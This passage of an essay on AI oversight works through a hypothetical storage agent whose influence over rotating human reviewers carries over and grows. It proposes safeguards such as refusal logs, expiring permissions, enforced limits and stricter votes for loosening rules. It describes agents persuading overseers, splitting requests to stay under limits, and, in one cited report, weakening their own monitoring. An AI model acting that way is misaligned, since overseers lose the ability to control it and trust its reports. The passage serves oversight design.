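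A lighter alternative is to ask the reviewer a question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Reviewers asked about a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than reviewers asked what would happen if a step changed, but neither group differed reliably from reviewers asked nothing. Asking both questions did no better, though participants rated that version the most helpful. One analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the question about assumptions to less accurate feedback. A company should therefore test a question on cases with planted errors before adding it to every request.

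### Marked passages and compulsory lists

Each sentence in the agent's draft can carry a mark that D removes only after checking the sentence against the log. H can then see which claims rely only on the agent's word.

A general label such as "written with AI" probably helps much less. Wang and colleagues' participants already distrusted the AI summaries and ranked them as more helpful than the reviews only 15.6% of the time, yet the summary had influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases. The researchers point out that a warning meant to make people sceptical may not help people who are already sceptical and don't notice the influence. With marks on individual sentences, H at least knows what to look up, but the marks fail if D clears all of them at once on the last afternoon.

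Whether refusals are included should not depend on anyone's choice. The approval software can automatically attach a list of every refusal, every request that the agent changed or withdrew after a question, and every objection that a colleague overruled. For D's storage requests, this would restore the nine missing refusals of administrator rights with almost no extra work.

The list can't include questions that D never asked. Reviewers may also stop recording doubts if they know a successor will read them, or may send a request back informally so that it never counts as a refusal. H's own first views help with this because they give the company a record from before H had colleagues or a note to follow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that committing to a view beforehand leaves an audit trail. Six months later, H can compare current decisions with those first views and try to explain what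 changed.

### Thresholds, expiry dates and the original standard

H also learns by watching E, F and G, and changing the note can't prevent that. A written threshold gives all four reviewers something besides the last approval to compare requests with. For example, one reviewer could approve up to 60 minutes of administrator rights, while anything longer would need a second reviewer and a recorded reason. If the software enforces the limit, no reviewer can approve a 63-minute request alone.

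Manheim and Homewood explain when such limits can replace human judgment. Engineers can set limits in advance for a device such as a fuel-injector pump because they can describe every situation it will face. Fixed limits are not enough when conditions change or the range of actions is open. If the company's archive doubles in size, an honest clean-up may need 100 minutes, and the reviewers will approve exceptions until they become routine. An agent could also stay under the limit by asking for 55 minutes twice, so the threshold should cover the day's total as well.

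Standing permissions should expire when the person who granted them leaves. The carry-over of D's permissions then falls from 1 to 0 unless H renews them. If D granted 40 permissions, reviewing them at five minutes each would take H 3 hours and 20 minutes. Faced with all 40 renewals on one screen, H would probably accept them all. It would be better for each expired permission to return to "ask", so that H decides when the agent next makes a request of that kind. The software must also record who granted each permission, including those in shared files.

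A team can apply these rules correctly and still drift in the judgments the rules leave open. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They disagreed with almost 30% of the clots it reported at first, and with about 13% by the second year. The fall could mean that they had learned how good the AI was or that they had begun to question it less.

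To guard against this drift, the storage team could check its decisions against its original standard twice a year. The current reviewers would judge 30 requests from the first quarter without seeing the outcomes, then read what the original reviewers, A, B, C and D, decided and why. The original decisions shouldn't be treated as automatically correct, since that team may have been too strict. But anyone who approves a request that A refused would have to name what has changed, such as a new backup or a narrower permission.

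Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If H spent an hour clearing old backups by hand, H would learn how long the job takes and which rights it needs. Manual work lets H check these things directly, just as newcomers in the dark-room experiments could always look at the light for themselves. It is slower than letting the agent do the job, and H may make mistakes that the agent would not.

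### Making rules harder to loosen

The head of infrastructure works with the agent every day and also decides how closely people supervise it. The company could give that decision to someone who does not use the agent, such as a security officer. The officer would have less contact with the agent, which should limit its new influence, and would not personally gain from faster approvals.

However, Manheim and Homewood stress that an overseer must understand a system's parts and how it responds to change, so an officer who has never worked with the agent will need someone to explain these things. If the agent writes that explanation, the company loses most of the benefit of separating the roles.

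The officer therefore needs evidence from a second source, such as storage hardware logs that record how long jobs took, or complaints from other departments about what went wrong. A different AI model could analyse these records, but only if it has not seen the agent's analysis, which it might otherwise repeat. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was instructed to assess each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in its own list in 48% of sampled cases when its input included them, compared with 3% when it had not seen them.

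Disclosing AI help mainly benefits whoever inherits the rule. A note that AI helped with drafting soon appears on every document, and readers learn little from it. It is more useful to file the final rule with the agent's original draft and the question that prompted that draft.

A company can also require more support for loosening a rule than for tightening it. Suppose a committee of five votes on proposals to loosen a rule, and each member supports a bad proposal 40% of the time and a good one 80% of the time.

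| Votes needed to loosen a rule | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 9% | 74% |

The higher threshold blocks most of the bad changes that would otherwise pass, but it also blocks about a fifth of the good ones. Its advantage depends on members judging separately. If all five rely on the same memo from the agent and reach the same conclusion, 40% of bad changes pass under either threshold.

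A month's delay before the vote would also give the agent's influence time to fade. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than half of a persuasive conversation's effect was gone after a month. The agent could still repeat its case during that month, so the company should close the file when the delay starts.

If rules are easier to tighten than to loosen, restrictions will accumulate. Each new restriction sends more requests to the reviewers, and approval fatigue may then undo the benefit. Any restriction that produces many requests and no refusals should be reviewed on a fixed date, using evidence prepared by someone other than the agent.

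### The storage team with these measures

Some of these measures act when D hands over to H, while others act on decisions throughout the year.

| Measure | What it mainly lowers | Effect in the storage team |
|---|---|---|
| Log sample and first view before the note | Carry-over | H forms an impression that D did not supply |
| Automatic list of refusals and objections | Carry-over | The nine missing refusals reach H |
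| Permissions that lapse when D leaves | Carry-over | H decides again about storage rights |
| Return to the original standard | Carry-over | E, F and G have to justify what they teach H |
| First view before the agent's explanation | New influence | H judges risky requests before the agent argues for them |
| Enforced 60-minute limit | New influence | Small increases no longer add up |
| Separate policy-setter with a second source | New influence | The agent has less say in which requests H sees |
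| Delay and higher vote for loosening | New influence | A persuasive memo is less likely to become a rule |

In the earlier example with an agent-drafted note, carry-over was 0.73 and new influence was 10 minutes a year, which leads to a long-run shift of 37 minutes. Suppose the handover measures lower carry-over to 0.50 and the other measures halve new influence. No experiment has measured either effect, so these figures only illustrate how the two kinds of measure differ.

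| | After 1 year | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37 minutes | 37 | 37 |
| Lower carry-over only | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Lower new influence only | 32 | 26 | 19 |
| Both | 24 | 13 | 10 |

Lowering carry-over works sooner because it removes influence that has already built up. Lowering new influence takes longer but, with these numbers, ends at about the same level. A company that has just discovered a large shift should therefore start with the handovers. One that is only now installing an agent has little influence to carry over, so it should start with the daily requests. Changing how long reviewers serve or overlap would also change these figures.

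### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't address influence that passes between overseers. Under *Article 14*, in the text published by the European Commission, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

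The article does not mention rotation, handover notes or successors. Its closest provision requires at least two competent people to verify separately any identification a system makes from biometric data before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. That minimum would be too short for H if D's nine refusals of administrator rights all came in the first half of a one-year term, because a company that kept logs for only six months would have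 deleted the records of those refusals before H arrived.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers postponed them in mid-2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. An agent that manages an ordinary company's storage is probably not high-risk.

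The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied to AI systems in general. Organisations had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A company could meet much of the purpose of that requirement by telling H about automation bias on the first day, and still hand H a page with nine refusals missing.

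### Every safeguard has an owner

Someone decides when permissions expire, which logs H samples and what counts as a second source. The agent can influence that person and anyone appointed to supervise them, so adding levels of supervision doesn't eliminate the problem.

Choosing more senior overseers doesn't end the regress, because expertise only partly protects people from an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The error rate was high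 and the system was simulated, so these figures don't predict errors in a real clinic.

A company can make influence harder to spread, though no arrangement is perfectly safe. Suppose a harmful change needs the agreement of three people, and the agent would persuade each of them 30% of the time. If they judge independently, the agent persuades all three 2.7% of the time, but if they all read the same account and react alike, it persuades all three 30% of the time. Adding an owner therefore helps only if that person uses different evidence and has little contact with the agent.

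Safeguards also differ in what a persuaded owner has to do to defeat them. A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone visibly extends it, but an owner who loses interest in a monthly audit can let it lapse by doing nothing. Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument for measures such as breaks, rotation and planted errors, which don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the moment of decision. The company should keep the settings for all of these where the agent cannot edit them, since OpenAI has reported agents that weakened their own monitoring.

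### Would automated checks do better?

A more practical objection is that human approval is a weak safeguard, and the company might protect its storage better by replacing most approvals with an automated check than by rotating reviewers and managing what they read. Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as doctors working with it.

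This is probably correct for frequent requests with clear right answers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for properties that don't need human judgment. Reviewers could then spend their time on a few serious requests.

But the same version of an automated check makes the same mistakes every quarter, so any blind spot has a carry-over of 1 until somebody changes the model or its instructions. If the agent and the check come from one developer, they may share blind spots, and replacing all four reviewers would not reveal them. The company would need to test the check with new dangerous requests and sometimes rotate in a check from another supplier.

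Someone also has to decide what the check should block, and judge whether a missed deletion was an error or an acceptable risk. These decisions depend on the company's values as well as technical accuracy. When fewer requests reach reviewers, an agent has less opportunity to influence H and more to gain from influencing the person who adjusts the check. If that person is still the head of infrastructure and works from the agent's incident summaries, the safeguards for policy-setters will matter more than any change to the reviewers' rotation.
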